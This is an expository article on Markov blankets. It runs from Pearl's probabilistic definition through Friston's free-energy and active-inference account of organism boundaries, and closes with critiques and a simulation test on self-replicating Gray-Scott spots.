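# Markov blankets in active inference and in AI alignment work on agent boundaries

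## What a Markov blanket is in a probabilistic model

A Markov blanket is a set of variables that separates one part of a probabilistic model from the rest. Given the values of the variables in the blanket, the variables outside it give no further information about those inside. The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the term in 1988 as an aid to calculation, and his meaning is exact and rather modest. The neuroscientist Karl Friston later applied it to the edge of a living organism, and researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, applied it to the edge of an agent. They may not all mean the same thing by it.

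### Variables, arrows and independence

A random variable is a quantity whose value is uncertain, such as whether it is raining. A model of several random variables has to assign a probability to every combination of their values, and each added yes-or-no variable doubles the number of combinations. A Bayesian network uses a graph to reduce the number of probabilities the model must specify. Each variable is a node, with an arrow pointing to it from every variable it directly depends on. Those variables are its parents, and it is their child. The arrows may never form a loop.

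The standard illustration, which Pearl (2014), in *Graphical Models for Probabilistic and Causal Reasoning*, repeats, has five variables. The season influences whether it rains and whether the sprinkler is on, rain and sprinkler both influence whether the pavement is wet, and wetness influences whether it is slippery. The probability of any full combination is then a product with one factor for each variable given its parents:

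$$P(\text{season})\;P(\text{rain}\mid\text{season})\;P(\text{sprinkler}\mid\text{season})\;P(\text{wet}\mid\text{rain},\text{sprinkler})\;P(\text{slippery}\mid\text{wet})$$

No arrow runs from season to slipperiness. The season affects how slippery the pavement is only by affecting whether it is wet, so someone who knows the pavement is wet learns nothing more about its slipperiness from the season.

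*Conditional Independence and Its Representations* (Pearl, Geiger and Verma, 1989) defines conditional independence for any three separate sets of variables. X and Y are conditionally independent given Z when $P(x,y\mid z)=P(x\mid z)\,P(y\mid z)$ for all values $x$, $y$ and $z$ with $P(z)>0$. For someone who knows Z, learning Y does not change the probabilities for X. The definition concerns prediction, so Y may still act on X, as winter does when it makes pavements slippery. The philosopher Clark likewise writes in *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket* that a Markov blanket fixes the state of a node statistically, not causally.

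### Measuring how much gets through

Independence is all or nothing, while dependence comes in degrees. Mutual information measures the degree in bits, as the average amount by which learning one variable reduces uncertainty about another. (The outcome of a fair coin toss is worth one bit.) Conditional mutual information is the same quantity for someone who already knows a third variable:

$$I(X;Y\mid Z)=\sum_{x,y,z}P(x,y,z)\,\log_2\frac{P(x,y\mid z)}{P(x\mid z)\,P(y\mid z)}$$

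If X and Y are conditionally independent given Z, the fraction equals 1 everywhere, so its logarithm is 0 and the sum is 0. Otherwise, the sum is positive.

For example, let three variables form a chain E → B → V, where E is an environment, B is a boundary and V is whatever lies behind the boundary. E is 0 or 1 with equal probability. B copies E with a 10% chance of error, and V copies B with an independent 10% chance of error. V differs from E when exactly one of the two copies has an error, which happens with probability 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. Someone who sees only V can therefore guess E correctly 82% of the time. Seeing V reduces the uncertainty about E from 1 bit to about 0.68 bits, so E and V share about 0.32 bits of information.

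Now suppose that B is 1. Then E is 1 with probability 0.9, V is 1 with probability 0.9, and both are 1 with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. The joint probability is also the product of the separate probabilities for every other combination of values, because errors in the two copies are independent. The conditional mutual information between E and V given B is therefore zero, so B is a Markov blanket for V, and also for E.

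A small leak breaks this condition. Suppose that on one occasion in ten V bypasses B and is a perfect copy of E. E and V now share about 0.006 bits given B, so B is strictly no longer a blanket. Pearl's definition does not allow for approximate blankets, but measuring the shared information shows that the leak is tiny. Anyone who wants to apply the idea to cells or people, whose boundaries all leak a little, will need a measure of this kind.

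### Common effects

In the chain, knowing the middle variable makes the two ends independent. With other arrangements of arrows, learning a variable can make two independent variables dependent. For example, if X and Y are independent fair bits and Z is their exclusive-or (XOR), which is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they match, then X and Y share one bit of information given Z, because X and Z together determine Y.

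A node where two arrows meet, like Z, is a collider. Pearl and Russell (2010), in *Bayesian Networks*, give the example of two fair coins and a bell that rings whenever either coin comes up heads. If the bell rings and one coin shows tails, the other must show heads. Conditional on whether the bell rings, the coins have about 0.19 bits of mutual information on average. The wet pavement in the sprinkler network is also a collider. Seeing that the pavement is wet makes rain more likely, and then finding the sprinkler running makes rain less likely. Pearl and Russell call this "explaining away".

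Observing a descendant of the collider has the same effect. Slipperiness is evidence of wetness, so learning that the pavement is slippery also makes rain and sprinkler dependent, even for someone who knows the season. Pearl's general test for reading independence off a graph, d-separation, accounts for this. A set Z blocks a path between two nodes if the path contains a node in Z that is not a collider on that path, or a collider that is not in Z and has no descendants in Z. If Z blocks every path between X and Y, they are conditionally independent given Z. The 1989 paper reports proofs that the test is sound and that it finds every independence that follows from the way the graph was built.

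### Pearl's blanket

In Pearl's 1988 definition, a Markov blanket of a variable X within a set of variables is any subset of the other variables given which X is conditionally independent of the rest. In the graph of a Bayesian network, as Pearl and colleagues state, a node's parents, its children, and its children's other parents form a Markov blanket of that node.

The probability of rain given everything else depends only on the factors of the product above that contain rain, namely $P(\text{rain}\mid\text{season})$ and $P(\text{wet}\mid\text{rain},\text{sprinkler})$. The other factors have the same value whether or not it rains, so they cancel. The blanket of rain therefore consists of the other variables in these two factors, which are the season, the wetness and the sprinkler. It includes the sprinkler, the other parent of wetness, because the evidence that wetness gives for rain depends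 on whether the sprinkler is on. The same calculation gives a blanket for every node in the network.

| Variable | Parents | Children | Children's other parents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Season | none | rain, sprinkler | none |
| Rain | season | wet | sprinkler |
| Sprinkler | season | wet | rain |
| Wet | rain, sprinkler | slippery | none |
| Slippery | wet | none | none |

This is still the textbook account, and *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026), a survey of methods for inferring causes from data, gives the same three kinds of neighbour. The blanket of a group of nodes consists of every member's parents, children and children's other parents, excluding the members themselves. This version is required when the interior has more than one variable.

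Pearl wanted blankets because they let a program update its estimate of one variable by looking only at that variable's blanket and ignoring everything else. In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, a critique of Friston's use of the idea, Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues describe a network of eighteen hidden variables and two observed ones. A common approximation method would update one hidden variable by averaging over the seventeen other hidden ones, but with the blanket, it needs to average over only six. They call a blanket a Pearl blanket when a scientist uses it this way, as a tool for drawing inferences with a model.

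The definition of a Markov blanket does not limit its size. All the other variables together form a blanket for any node, and adding variables to a blanket always produces another blanket. Conditioning on a collider can connect two nodes that were separated, but adding one to a blanket cannot connect its node to any remaining variable, because the blanket already separates the node from every variable outside it. *Testing Causal Models with Hidden Variables in Polynomial Delay via Conditional Independencies* (2024) gives an example in which one variable has a blanket of four variables and another of three, with the smaller contained in the larger. Pearl calls a blanket a Markov boundary if no variable can be removed from it without it ceasing to be a blanket. Many authors, including Bruineberg and colleagues, now use "blanket" to mean this minimal set. The term "minimal blanket" is safer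 than "Markov boundary" when the text also discusses physical boundaries.

A variable can have two different minimal blankets. If we add to the chain a gauge that always shows the value of B, then B alone is a minimal blanket for E, and so is the gauge alone, since each determines the other. *Markov Blanket Discovery using Minimum Message Length* (2021) gives the usual condition that rules this out, called faithfulness, which requires that the probabilities contain no independences beyond those the graph implies. The gauge violates faithfulness because E is independent of B given the gauge, and the graph does not imply this.

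### Graphs that run in time

An organism and its surroundings act on each other, which forms a loop when drawn as a graph. Bayesian networks cannot contain such loops, so modelers unroll the graph in time, with a separate copy of every variable for each moment and arrows that run only from earlier copies to later ones. Pearl and Russell describe these dynamic Bayesian networks, in which a transition model gives the probabilities for the state at one moment based on the state at the moment before. Bruineberg and colleagues note that unrolling also turns the cycle of sensing and acting into an acyclic graph.

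Unrolling the model in time makes it harder to tell which variables separate which others. Take E, B and V again and let each depend on its own previous state and those of its neighbours. $E_{t+1}$ then depends on $E_t$ and $B_t$, $V_{t+1}$ on $V_t$ and $B_t$, and $B_{t+1}$ on all three. Although E and V never influence each other directly, $B_t$ does not in general separate $E_t$ from $V_t$, because $B_{t-1}$ influenced both and $B_t$ need not preserve the value of $B_{t-1}$. If $E_t$ and $V_t$ are both copies of $B_{t-1}$ with a 10% chance of error, and $B_t$ is an independent coin toss, then $E_t$ and $V_t$ share the same 0.32 bits as in the original chain, and knowing $B_t$ removes none of it.

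Conditioning on the entire history of B blocks that route but may open another, because $B_{t+1}$ is a collider, a common effect of $E_t$ and $V_t$. If $B_{t+1}$ is the exclusive-or of the two, anyone who knows $V_t$ and the history of B can work out $E_t$. $E_t$ is in the Markov blanket of $V_t$ because it is another parent of $V_t$'s child $B_{t+1}$, so the interior's blanket includes part of the environment.

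In *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, Beck and Ramstead (2025) define blankets over whole paths through time. They argue that if the inside and outside don't influence each other directly, they are independent given the boundary's path, because that path can be treated as a known force driving two separate systems. This holds when an experimenter imposes the boundary's path. When the path is only observed, the graph guarantees independence only if no boundary variable has parents both inside and outside. One way to meet this condition is to split the boundary into variables that receive no arrows from the inside and variables that receive none from the outside, as Friston's blanket does.

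### What a blanket is relative to

A variable's Markov blanket depends on which variables the model includes. If the sprinkler network omits wetness, slipperiness takes its place in the blanket of rain. Bruineberg and colleagues show the same thing with the knee-jerk reflex. In their graph, a doctor's intention moves a hammer, a patient's intention produces a command in the cortex, and both hammer and command act on neurons in the spine, which move the leg. The spinal neurons are a child of the cortical command and the hammer is another of their parents, so the doctor's hammer is part of the blanket of the patient's motor command. A hammer strikes a tendon, not a neuron, and if the graph includes the signal from the tendon, the hammer drops out of the blanket. But someone could then insert a further step between tendon and neuron, and Bruineberg and colleagues see no obvious place to stop.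 They conclude that conditional independence is itself relative to a model.

The graph does not determine which variables are internal, either. In their twenty-variable network, a blanket is defined only after someone chooses a node to count as internal, and choosing its neighbour instead gives another, equally valid blanket. In the three-variable chain, the boundary B is a blanket for the interior V, but the environment E and V together are equally a blanket for B.

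Beck and Ramstead, who work within Friston's framework, concede that a Markov blanket indicates a possible division of a system into two interacting parts "and nothing else". Every node in a Bayesian network has a Markov blanket, including nodes for things that are not agents. For example, the blanket of rain consists of the season, the sprinkler and the wet pavement.

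## Friston's Markov blanket as the boundary of a living thing

In *Life as we know it*, Friston (2013) applied Pearl's definition to physical systems that change over time. He began with the physicist Erwin Schrödinger's question of how physics and chemistry can account for the events inside the boundary of a living organism. Friston answered that the boundary itself accounts for much of what makes the organism look alive. If a system has a Markov blanket and settles into a lasting pattern of behaviour, he argued, the part inside the blanket will appear to model the part outside and to act so as to keep itself intact.

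The argument is a version of the free energy principle, which Friston had already applied to the brain. The earlier version held that organisms must minimise a quantity called free energy because otherwise they would disperse. In the 2013 paper, Friston reversed this and claimed that anything that exists will appear to minimise free energy. Perception and action are both parts of this process, which he calls active inference. *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (Friston, 2019) extended the argument from organisms to anything distinguishable from its surroundings, and *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) shortened the derivation. Some definitions, including that of the blanket, changed between versions.

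### The cell and its four kinds of state

Friston calls the variables of a physical system its states and sorts them into four sets. His standard example is a single cell.

| Set | In a cell | States that directly influence it |
|---|---|---|
| External states, $\eta$ | the surroundings | external, sensory, active |
| Sensory states, $s$ | the cell surface | external, sensory, active |
| Active states, $a$ | filaments of the cytoskeleton, beneath the surface | sensory, active, internal |
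| Internal states, $\mu$ | the chemistry inside the cell | sensory, active, internal |

The sensory and active states together form the blanket, $b=(s,a)$. The equations of motion have the same structure:

$$\begin{aligned}\dot\eta&=f_\eta(\eta,s,a)+\omega_\eta\\ \dot s&=f_s(\eta,s,a)+\omega_s\\ \dot a&=f_a(s,a,\mu)+\omega_a\\ \dot\mu&=f_\mu(s,a,\mu)+\omega_\mu\end{aligned}$$

A dot means a rate of change. Each $f$ is a flow, the systematic part of the change, and each $\omega$ is a random fluctuation, such as the jostling of molecules by heat. The fluctuations of the four sets are independent of one another.

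The internal states $\mu$ do not appear in the first two equations, and the external states $\eta$ do not appear in the last two. Sugar in the surrounding fluid can therefore change the chemistry inside the cell only through the surface, and the chemistry can change the fluid only through the filaments and whatever they move. The outside also does not act directly on the active states, and the inside does not act directly on the sensory states. Real cells make receptor proteins and install them in their own surface, so in this scheme the machinery that installs them has to count as active.

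Pearl's blanket has no such division. According to Friston and colleagues, four sets are the fewest that allow one-way influences across the blanket while keeping the independence between inside and outside. A sensory state may act on the interior without the interior acting back on it. The division also ensures that no blanket variable has parents on both sides, which is the condition given above for the boundary's path to separate inside from outside.

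### Why short-range forces should produce a blanket

Friston expects to find Markov blankets in nature because many forces act only over short distances. Two molecules on opposite sides of a cell membrane are too far apart to affect each other directly, so any influence between them has to pass through whatever lies in between. Friston argues that if direct interactions between distant parts are negligible, the parts in between, such as the membrane, necessarily form a Markov blanket.

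For a blanket to exist, the pattern of which parts influence which must also change slowly compared with the states themselves. Friston says that a candle flame cannot have a Markov blanket because the flux of gas from its surface destroys any pattern of interactions almost at once.

To show a blanket forming without being built in, Friston simulated a "primordial soup" of 128 particles. Each particle had a position and three "electrochemical" states that varied chaotically. Particles affected one another's electrochemical states only within a distance of one unit, repelled each other strongly at close range, and attracted each other weakly if their states were similar. A weak force pulled all the particles towards the centre. Friston also prevented a random third of the particles from influencing the electrochemical states of the others.

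After 2,048 simulated seconds, Friston recorded which particles had interacted during the last 256 seconds. He chose the eight most tightly interconnected particles as the internal ones and used Pearl's rule to find their blanket. Blanket particles counted as sensory if external particles influenced them, and as active otherwise. The internal particles sat close together, with the blanket around them and the active particles supporting the sensory ones, much as a cytoskeleton supports a membrane. However, Friston chose the number eight himself, and the same simulated soup contains other blankets around other sets of particles.

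He then tested whether the interior carried information about the outside. He used the electrochemical activity of the internal particles to predict the movements of each of 82 external ones, and compared the results with a control that reversed the external movements in time. Five external particles were more predictable than the most predictable one in the control. Friston calculates that the probability of this happening by chance is about 0.0005. The best-predicted particle was the farthest from the interior. The test gives good evidence of a statistical link across the blanket, but Friston acknowledges that it leaves open whether the interior is predicting events outside or causing them.

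In a last set of runs, Friston stopped the active, sensory or internal particles from influencing their neighbours' electrochemical states. The cluster fell apart each time, so its structure depended on these interactions. That supports the comparison with a living cell, which also has to keep working to stay intact.

### Steady states and surprise

The next step requires the system to be ergodic, meaning that over a long enough time, the fraction of time it spends in a given condition equals the probability of finding it there at a random moment. These probabilities make up a steady-state density, $p(x)$, which does not change with time. A cell is not permanent, but the assumption only has to hold over the timescale of interest, which is seconds to hours for the cellular processes in the 2013 paper.

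The surprise of a condition is $\Im(x)=-\ln p(x)$, so rare conditions have high surprise. For a cell, an interior that is far too acid is very surprising, in the sense that living cells are hardly ever found that way. Friston uses a standard result that relates the flow at steady state to surprise:

$$f(x)=(Q-\Gamma)\,\nabla\Im(x)$$

Here $\nabla\Im$ is the direction in which surprise rises most steeply, and $\Gamma$ is the strength of the random fluctuations. The term with $-\Gamma$ moves the system towards less surprising conditions and exactly offsets the spreading caused by the fluctuations. The matrix $Q$ is antisymmetric, so its term circulates along lines of equal surprise. Friston calls this circulation the solenoidal flow. In the 2013 paper he compares the combined flow to walking up a winding mountain path, where height represents probability. The formula above assumes that $Q$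 and $\Gamma$ are constant. If they vary from place to place, the flow contains a further correction term.

A chemical mixture that has stopped reacting has no solenoidal flow. Living things have it because they are out of equilibrium, with matter and energy constantly passing through them. Because of this flow, the missing influences in the equations of motion do not automatically produce a Markov blanket.

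### Independence at one moment and independence of whole histories

There are two ways to say that the blanket separates the cell from its surroundings. One concerns a single moment. At steady state, someone who knows the blanket's present condition learns nothing about the present outside from the present inside:

$$p(\eta,\mu\mid b)=p(\eta\mid b)\,p(\mu\mid b)$$

*Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* (2022) calls this the "traditional" formulation. The other formulation concerns paths, which are whole histories over a stretch of time. Under it, the inside's path is independent of the outside's, given the blanket's entire path and the initial state of everything.

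The path version follows directly from the equations of motion. If we cut time into short steps, the probability of each step is a product of four factors, one for each equation:

$$p(x_{t+1}\mid x_t)=p(\eta_{t+1}\mid\eta_t,b_t)\;p(s_{t+1}\mid\eta_t,b_t)\;p(a_{t+1}\mid\mu_t,b_t)\;p(\mu_{t+1}\mid\mu_t,b_t)$$

The first two factors do not contain $\mu$ and the last two do not contain $\eta$. The product over all the steps is therefore a function of the external and blanket paths times a function of the internal and blanket paths, so the external and internal paths are independent given the blanket path. The derivation does not assume a steady state. Friston and colleagues give it in continuous time and call the absence of direct influence between inside and outside a necessary and sufficient condition for something to exist, in the sense of being distinguishable from everything else.

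The single-moment version does not follow, because the blanket's past can affect both sides without showing in its present state, as in the loop of environment, boundary and interior above. Suppose a pump in the cell membrane moved acid from the inside to the outside ten seconds ago and is now idle. Someone who knows only that the pump is idle now can still learn something about the fluid outside by measuring the inside.

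Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020), in *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, proved the point with a system of four numbers:

$$\begin{aligned}\dot\eta&=-\eta-\tfrac23 s-\tfrac23 a+\omega_\eta\\ \dot s&=-\tfrac23\eta-s-\tfrac23 a+\omega_s\\ \dot a&=-\tfrac23 s-a-\tfrac23\mu+\omega_a\\ \dot\mu&=-\tfrac23 s-\tfrac23 a-\mu+\omega_\mu\end{aligned}$$

These equations have exactly the form that Friston requires. However, in the steady-state density that Biehl and colleagues calculate, $\eta$ and $\mu$ have a correlation of about 0.15 given $s$ and $a$. Their conditional mutual information is about 0.017 bits, which is small but not zero.

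The formula for the flow shows how this can happen. The direct influence of $\eta$ on $\mu$ is a sum of terms. One is proportional to the mixed second derivative of surprise, $\partial^2\Im/\partial\eta\,\partial\mu$, which must be zero if $\eta$ and $\mu$ are independent given the blanket. The others come from the solenoidal flow, by way of $s$ and $a$. In the example, the first term is about 0.14 and the solenoidal terms are about −0.19 and 0.05. They sum to zero, so $\eta$ has no direct influence on $\mu$ even though the two are dependent given the blanket.

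Friston and colleagues avoid this by assuming that each term is zero separately, and they describe cases where nonzero terms cancel as edge cases. But in the family of systems that Biehl and colleagues studied, cancellation is the norm. With one of the two coupling strengths fixed, independence holds only for a few exact values of the other. Their paper also gives a system with the reverse property, in which inside and outside influence each other directly but are independent given the blanket at steady state. The absence of direct influence therefore doesn't imply independence given the blanket, and independence doesn't imply the absence of direct influence.

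The steady-state blanket therefore needs an extra assumption, which restricts the solenoidal flow between the outer pair of sets (external and sensory) and the inner pair (active and internal). Biehl and colleagues examined an earlier, stronger restriction and found that, combined with the equations of motion, it prevents sensory states from acting directly on internal states. The four sets then interact in a chain, and the sensory states can hardly be called sensory. The 2022 version is weaker and lets sensory states influence internal states directly.

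### Free energy

The physicist Richard Feynman introduced this kind of free energy to solve difficult integrals in quantum physics, and statisticians later adopted it to approximate calculations that are too hard to do exactly. Let $q_\mu(\eta)$ be a probability distribution over external states that depends on the cell's internal state $\mu$. Then

$$F(s,a,\mu)=\underbrace{-\ln p(s,a,\mu)}_{\text{surprise}}+\underbrace{D\big[q_\mu(\eta)\,\|\,p(\eta\mid s,a,\mu)\big]}_{\text{divergence}}$$

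The surprise is that of the cell's internal and blanket states. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D$ measures how far $q_\mu$ is from the actual probabilities of the external states given the cell's states. It is the average, under $q_\mu$, of the logarithm of the ratio of $q_\mu$ to those probabilities. $D$ is never negative and is zero only if the two are the same, so free energy is never lower than surprise.

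For example, a cell might spend 80% of its time in sugary fluid and have one receptor, which is occupied 90% of the time when sugar is present and 10% of the time when it is not. For simplicity, only the receptor's state counts toward surprise here. The receptor is occupied 74% of the time overall, so finding it occupied has a surprise of about 0.43 bits and finding it empty about 1.94 bits.

If the receptor is empty, the actual probability of sugar is about 31%. If the cell's internal state still corresponds to a probability of 80%, the divergence is about 0.74 bits and the free energy is about 2.69 bits. Changing the internal state to match the actual 31% lowers the free energy to 1.94 bits, the minimum while the receptor is empty. If the cell swims until its receptor is occupied and its internal state changes to match, the free energy falls to 0.43 bits. Friston identifies the change in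 internal state with perception and the movement with action.

### How internal states become beliefs

This example assumed that the cell's internal state corresponds to a probability of sugar. Friston wanted to derive such a correspondence from the blanket. He started from an apparent paradox. By the equations of motion, the flow of the internal and active states does not depend on the external states. In the formula for steady-state flow, however, this flow follows the gradient of $\Im(\eta,s,a,\mu)$, which does depend on them. As Friston puts it, the internal and active states "behave as if they know where they are" among external conditions that the blanket hides from them.

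Averaging resolves the paradox. Since the flow is the same for every value of $\eta$, it equals its own average over $\eta$. Writing $v$ for the cell's states $(s,a,\mu)$, the average of the gradient is

$$\int p(\eta\mid v)\,\nabla_v\ln p(\eta,v)\,d\eta=\nabla_v\ln p(v)$$

because $p(\eta\mid v)/p(\eta,v)=1/p(v)$ for every $\eta$. So, leaving aside solenoidal flow between the sets, the internal and active states move towards conditions that are less surprising for the cell itself, and the average that guides them uses the probabilities of the external states given the cell's states.

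In 2013 Friston concluded that there is always some distribution $q_\mu(\eta)$, encoded by the internal states, for which this motion descends free energy and which ends up equal to the actual conditional distribution. Biehl and colleagues showed by counterexample that this lemma is false as he stated it. Later versions make the two distributions equal by definition. Friston and colleagues define $q$ as the distribution of external states given the sensory states, and label it with the most likely internal state given those sensory states. The divergence is then always zero, and free energy equals surprise.

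In 2013 the beliefs also belonged to the cell's actual internal state, whereas they now belong to its most likely one. The flow carries the actual state towards the most likely one and random fluctuations push it away, so the two are sure to stay close only if the distribution has a single sharp peak. "Belief" here is just a technical term for a probability distribution that corresponds to a state of the cell, and does not require the cell to be conscious or to have concepts.

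Friston and colleagues ask whether the talk of inference is "just teleological window-dressing". They reply that the most likely paths of the internal and active states are also the most likely paths of a Bayesian filter, an algorithm for tracking a hidden quantity from noisy measurements. The correspondence assumes that the cell's own dynamics have very little random fluctuation. They also point out that the argument is symmetric, so one can swap the labels of internal and external, and of active and sensory, and equally describe the surrounding fluid as inferring the state of the cell.

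### The synchronisation map

The correspondence between inside and outside also has to be consistent, meaning that blanket states with the same expected internal state must have the same expected external state. *Bayesian Mechanics for Stationary Processes* (2021) expresses this with a function $\sigma$ called the synchronisation map. If $\mu(b)$ and $\eta(b)$ are the expected internal and external states for a blanket state $b$, then $\sigma(\mu(b))=\eta(b)$. To calculate $\sigma$ for an expected internal state, we find a blanket state that produces it and look up the expected external state for that blanket state.

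This works only if the choice of blanket state makes no difference. Any two blanket states with the same expected interior must also have the same expected exterior:

$$\mu(b_1)=\mu(b_2)\;\Rightarrow\;\eta(b_1)=\eta(b_2)$$

Suppose one pattern of occupied receptors usually occurs in sugary fluid and another in salty fluid, but the chemistry inside the cell is on average the same for both. Then the average chemistry inside does not determine whether to expect sugar or salt outside, so there is no synchronisation map.

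In the simplest case, the interior, exterior and blanket states are each a single number, and the expected interior and exterior are proportional to the blanket state $b$. If $\mu(b)=0.5b$ and $\eta(b)=2b$, the map from expected interior to expected exterior is $\sigma(\mu)=4\mu$. If the expected interior is the same for every $b$ while the expected exterior varies, no map exists. *Bayesian Mechanics for Stationary Processes* illustrates both outcomes with a million samples from a Gaussian distribution that has a Markov blanket. The paper sorts the samples by blanket state, averages them, and compares the averages with the map's predictions. The predictions match in one system and fail in the other, although both have a blanket.

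A small interior makes failure more likely, because many surface states then have to share the same internal state. Friston and colleagues therefore limit the straightforward use of their principle to systems whose internal states and active states each outnumber their sensory states, which they describe as large particles with nontrivial internal dynamics. This makes a stone with a blanket a doubtful case, however long it lasts.

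### Blankets inside blankets

In the 2013 paper, the blanket of an animal encloses the blankets of its organs, which enclose the blankets of cells, which in turn enclose the blankets of nuclei. The 2019 monograph uses this nesting to define a thing. The states of a thing at one scale are mixtures of the blanket states of smaller things, which are defined the same way, so Friston never has to say what the smallest things are made of. The description at each scale leaves out the internal states of the things one scale down and keeps only the slow behaviour of their blankets.

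Friston illustrates how blankets nest by starting with a solar system, where a planet's surface is enough to describe it. Closer in, weather and geography matter, and closer still, the daily flow of commuters through a city. Each commuter has a blanket around a brain, and each neuron in that brain has a cell surface around its contents. The same mathematics applies at each level. *The Markov blankets of life* (2018) also describes living systems as "Markov blankets of Markov blankets", from cells up to persons. On this view, a blanket can extend beyond the skin to include parts of the local environment.

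Friston himself raised the question of which blankets belong to living things, since a system can have a great many and his argument gives every one of them an interior that appears to infer. He conjectured that living things have the blankets whose states vary least, meaning those with the lowest entropy. A cell's membrane, for example, changes slowly compared with the chemistry on either side of it. He added that low entropy is not enough, since a petrified stone has it too, while organisms move around and keep returning to a limited range of conditions.

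### The boundary and the five commitments

Friston and his followers differ in how literally they take the Markov blanket. Some passages treat it as something a system either has or lacks, as when Friston says a candle flame has none. *Active inference, enactivism and the hermeneutics of social cognition* defines an organism, in relation to its environment, by its Markov blanket, and compares the blanket to a cell wall. Clark reports that the philosopher Jakob Hohwy uses a blanket to set the limits of the mind, which in Hohwy's view begins at the sensory receptors and ends mainly in the spinal cord, where the brain delivers its predictions for movement.

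Other passages present the blanket as a definition. *Is the Free-Energy Principle a Formal Theory of Semantics?* describes it as a set of states "that we use to stipulatively individuate a system". *Some Interesting Observations on the Free Energy Principle*, a reply by Friston, Da Costa and Parr to Biehl and colleagues, likewise stipulates that a "thing" is whatever has a blanket. This reading can conflict with the other, because someone who stipulates a boundary cannot also claim to have discovered it. But even a stipulated blanket marks what belongs to the system, whereas Pearl's only had to shorten a calculation. Bruineberg and colleagues use the term "Friston blanket" for a blanket that is supposed to be the boundary between a system and its surroundings.

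The active inference meaning of "Markov blanket" thus includes five commitments beyond Pearl's definition:

1. **The blanket belongs to a dynamical system.** Its variables are states that change over time under flows and random fluctuations, and the blanket depends on which states influence which. The blanket of rain in the sprinkler network does not meet this condition.

2. **The blanket splits into sensory and active parts.** External states do not act directly on active states, and internal states do not act directly on sensory states. Together with the absence of direct influence between inside and outside, this is enough for path independence, without a steady state.

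3. **The inside infers the outside.** Internal states, or the most likely internal states, correspond to probability distributions over external states. This requires a consistent map from one to the other, which a blanket alone does not guarantee.

4. **The system persists by minimising free energy.** The internal and active states move on average towards conditions that are less surprising for the system, and this is how it resists dispersal. The derivation relies on a steady state and on restrictions on the solenoidal flow.

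5. **The blanket is the thing's real boundary.** It separates the cell from its surroundings, and does not merely separate variables that someone has chosen to model.

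## Whether Friston's blankets exist and what they would show

Friston's argument requires that real systems have Markov blankets and that having a blanket means the inside infers the outside. Either claim could be false even if the other is true. A bacterium could track the sugar around it very well with a membrane too leaky to be a blanket in the strict sense, and a patch of seawater could have a perfect blanket without inferring anything. Whether blankets exist is a question for proof and measurement, but what they would show is partly a philosophical question, on which the critics disagree among themselves.

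### Blankets away from equilibrium

Friston's 2019 monograph inferred that inside and outside are independent at a single moment because neither directly influences the other. Biehl and colleagues refuted this with counterexamples, and how much that matters depends on the solenoidal flow.

A system at equilibrium has no solenoidal flow, so nothing can cancel the mixed second derivative of surprise. Inside and outside are therefore independent given the blanket if and only if they do not influence each other directly. Living things are out of equilibrium, so this equivalence is not guaranteed for the systems Friston most wanted to describe.

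Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2022), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, studied linear systems whose parts are weakly coupled and subject to random fluctuations, which are about the simplest systems that can be out of equilibrium. They found that such systems do not generally have blankets, and that having one requires sparse coupling, with many of the possible connections missing. In the paper on knitting a blanket out of equilibrium, Aguilera and other co-authors found that even sparse coupling does not guarantee a blanket at steady state. They examined two sparsely connected models, a pair of coupled Lorenz systems (a standard example of chaos) and an Ising model (a network of units that switch between two states) driven away from equilibrium. The Ising model tended to depart further from having a blanket the further it was from equilibrium.

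None of this affects the blanket defined over whole histories, which follows from the equations of motion alone. But Friston's original argument that internal states encode beliefs starts from the steady state, so it requires independence at a single moment.

### A test on self-replicating spots

The Gray–Scott system is closer to an organism than the small or abstract models these results concern. In it, one chemical, the activator, makes more of itself by consuming a second, the substrate, which a steady feed replenishes. Both chemicals diffuse. With suitable settings, the activator forms round spots that grow, stretch and reproduce by splitting in two, and that compete for substrate and die when crowded. The spots hold together and exchange material with their surroundings, and each point in the system interacts directly only with nearby points. On Friston's account, the spots are good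 candidates for having blankets. Pearson (2026), in *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray-Scott Spots?*, tested whether they do.

Pearson simulated the chemicals on a grid of 1,024 by 1,024 points, on which a typical spot has a radius of about 20 points. An algorithm identified each spot by its activator concentration and separated spots that touched. Pearson represented the interior by the average activator concentration in the spot's core, and the exterior by the average in a ring just outside the edge, about as wide as the spot's radius. The blanket was the flux of each chemical across the edge, meaning the net amount diffusing in or out. One long run supplied 96,315 observations of spots, and each of three sets of separate runs supplied between 288,000 and 567,000.

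The spots met Friston's other requirements reasonably well. They moved slowly, by about 3% of their radius in the time a small disturbance of the background takes to fade. Substrate flowed in and activator flowed out in every case, which fits a division into sensory and active parts, although Pearson points out that this nearly follows from defining a spot as a region rich in activator. Friston also expects a blanket to change more slowly than the states on either side of it. The fluxes changed more slowly than the interior but about as fast as the exterior, so that requirement remains undecided.

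Pearson then ran a linear test of independence. The interior and exterior concentrations had a correlation of about −0.24, so spots with more activator inside tended to have less around them. After he removed from both whatever a straight-line fit to the flux could predict, the correlation was still about −0.19. This reduced their shared variance, which is the square of the correlation, by about 38 to 40% in both the long run and the separate runs, whereas a blanket should reduce it to zero.

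A linear test can miss dependence that does not follow a straight line, so Pearson also estimated conditional mutual information, in nats. (One nat is about 1.44 bits.)

| Known about the boundary | Dependence between inside and outside |
|---|---|
| nothing | 0.075 nats |
| flux of both chemicals | 0.130 nats |
| concentration of both chemicals at the edge | 0.061 nats |

Knowing the flux made the interior and exterior 73% more dependent. Dependence rose in all 20 random subsamples of 8,000 observations. As a check, Pearson shuffled the exterior values among spots with nearly the same flux, which destroys any link that the flux does not account for. In individual subsamples, the dependence given the flux was at least 21 standard deviations higher in the real data than in the shuffled data.

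Pearson's explanation is that flux is a collider. The rate of diffusion across an edge depends on the difference between the concentrations on its two sides, so the interior and exterior both act on the flux. If the flux were the inside concentration minus the outside one, a flux of 3 and an inside concentration of 5 would mean the outside concentration was 2. The coins and the bell work the same way. Knowing the concentration at the edge, which is a state of the boundary itself, did reduce the dependence between interior and exterior, but only by 19%.

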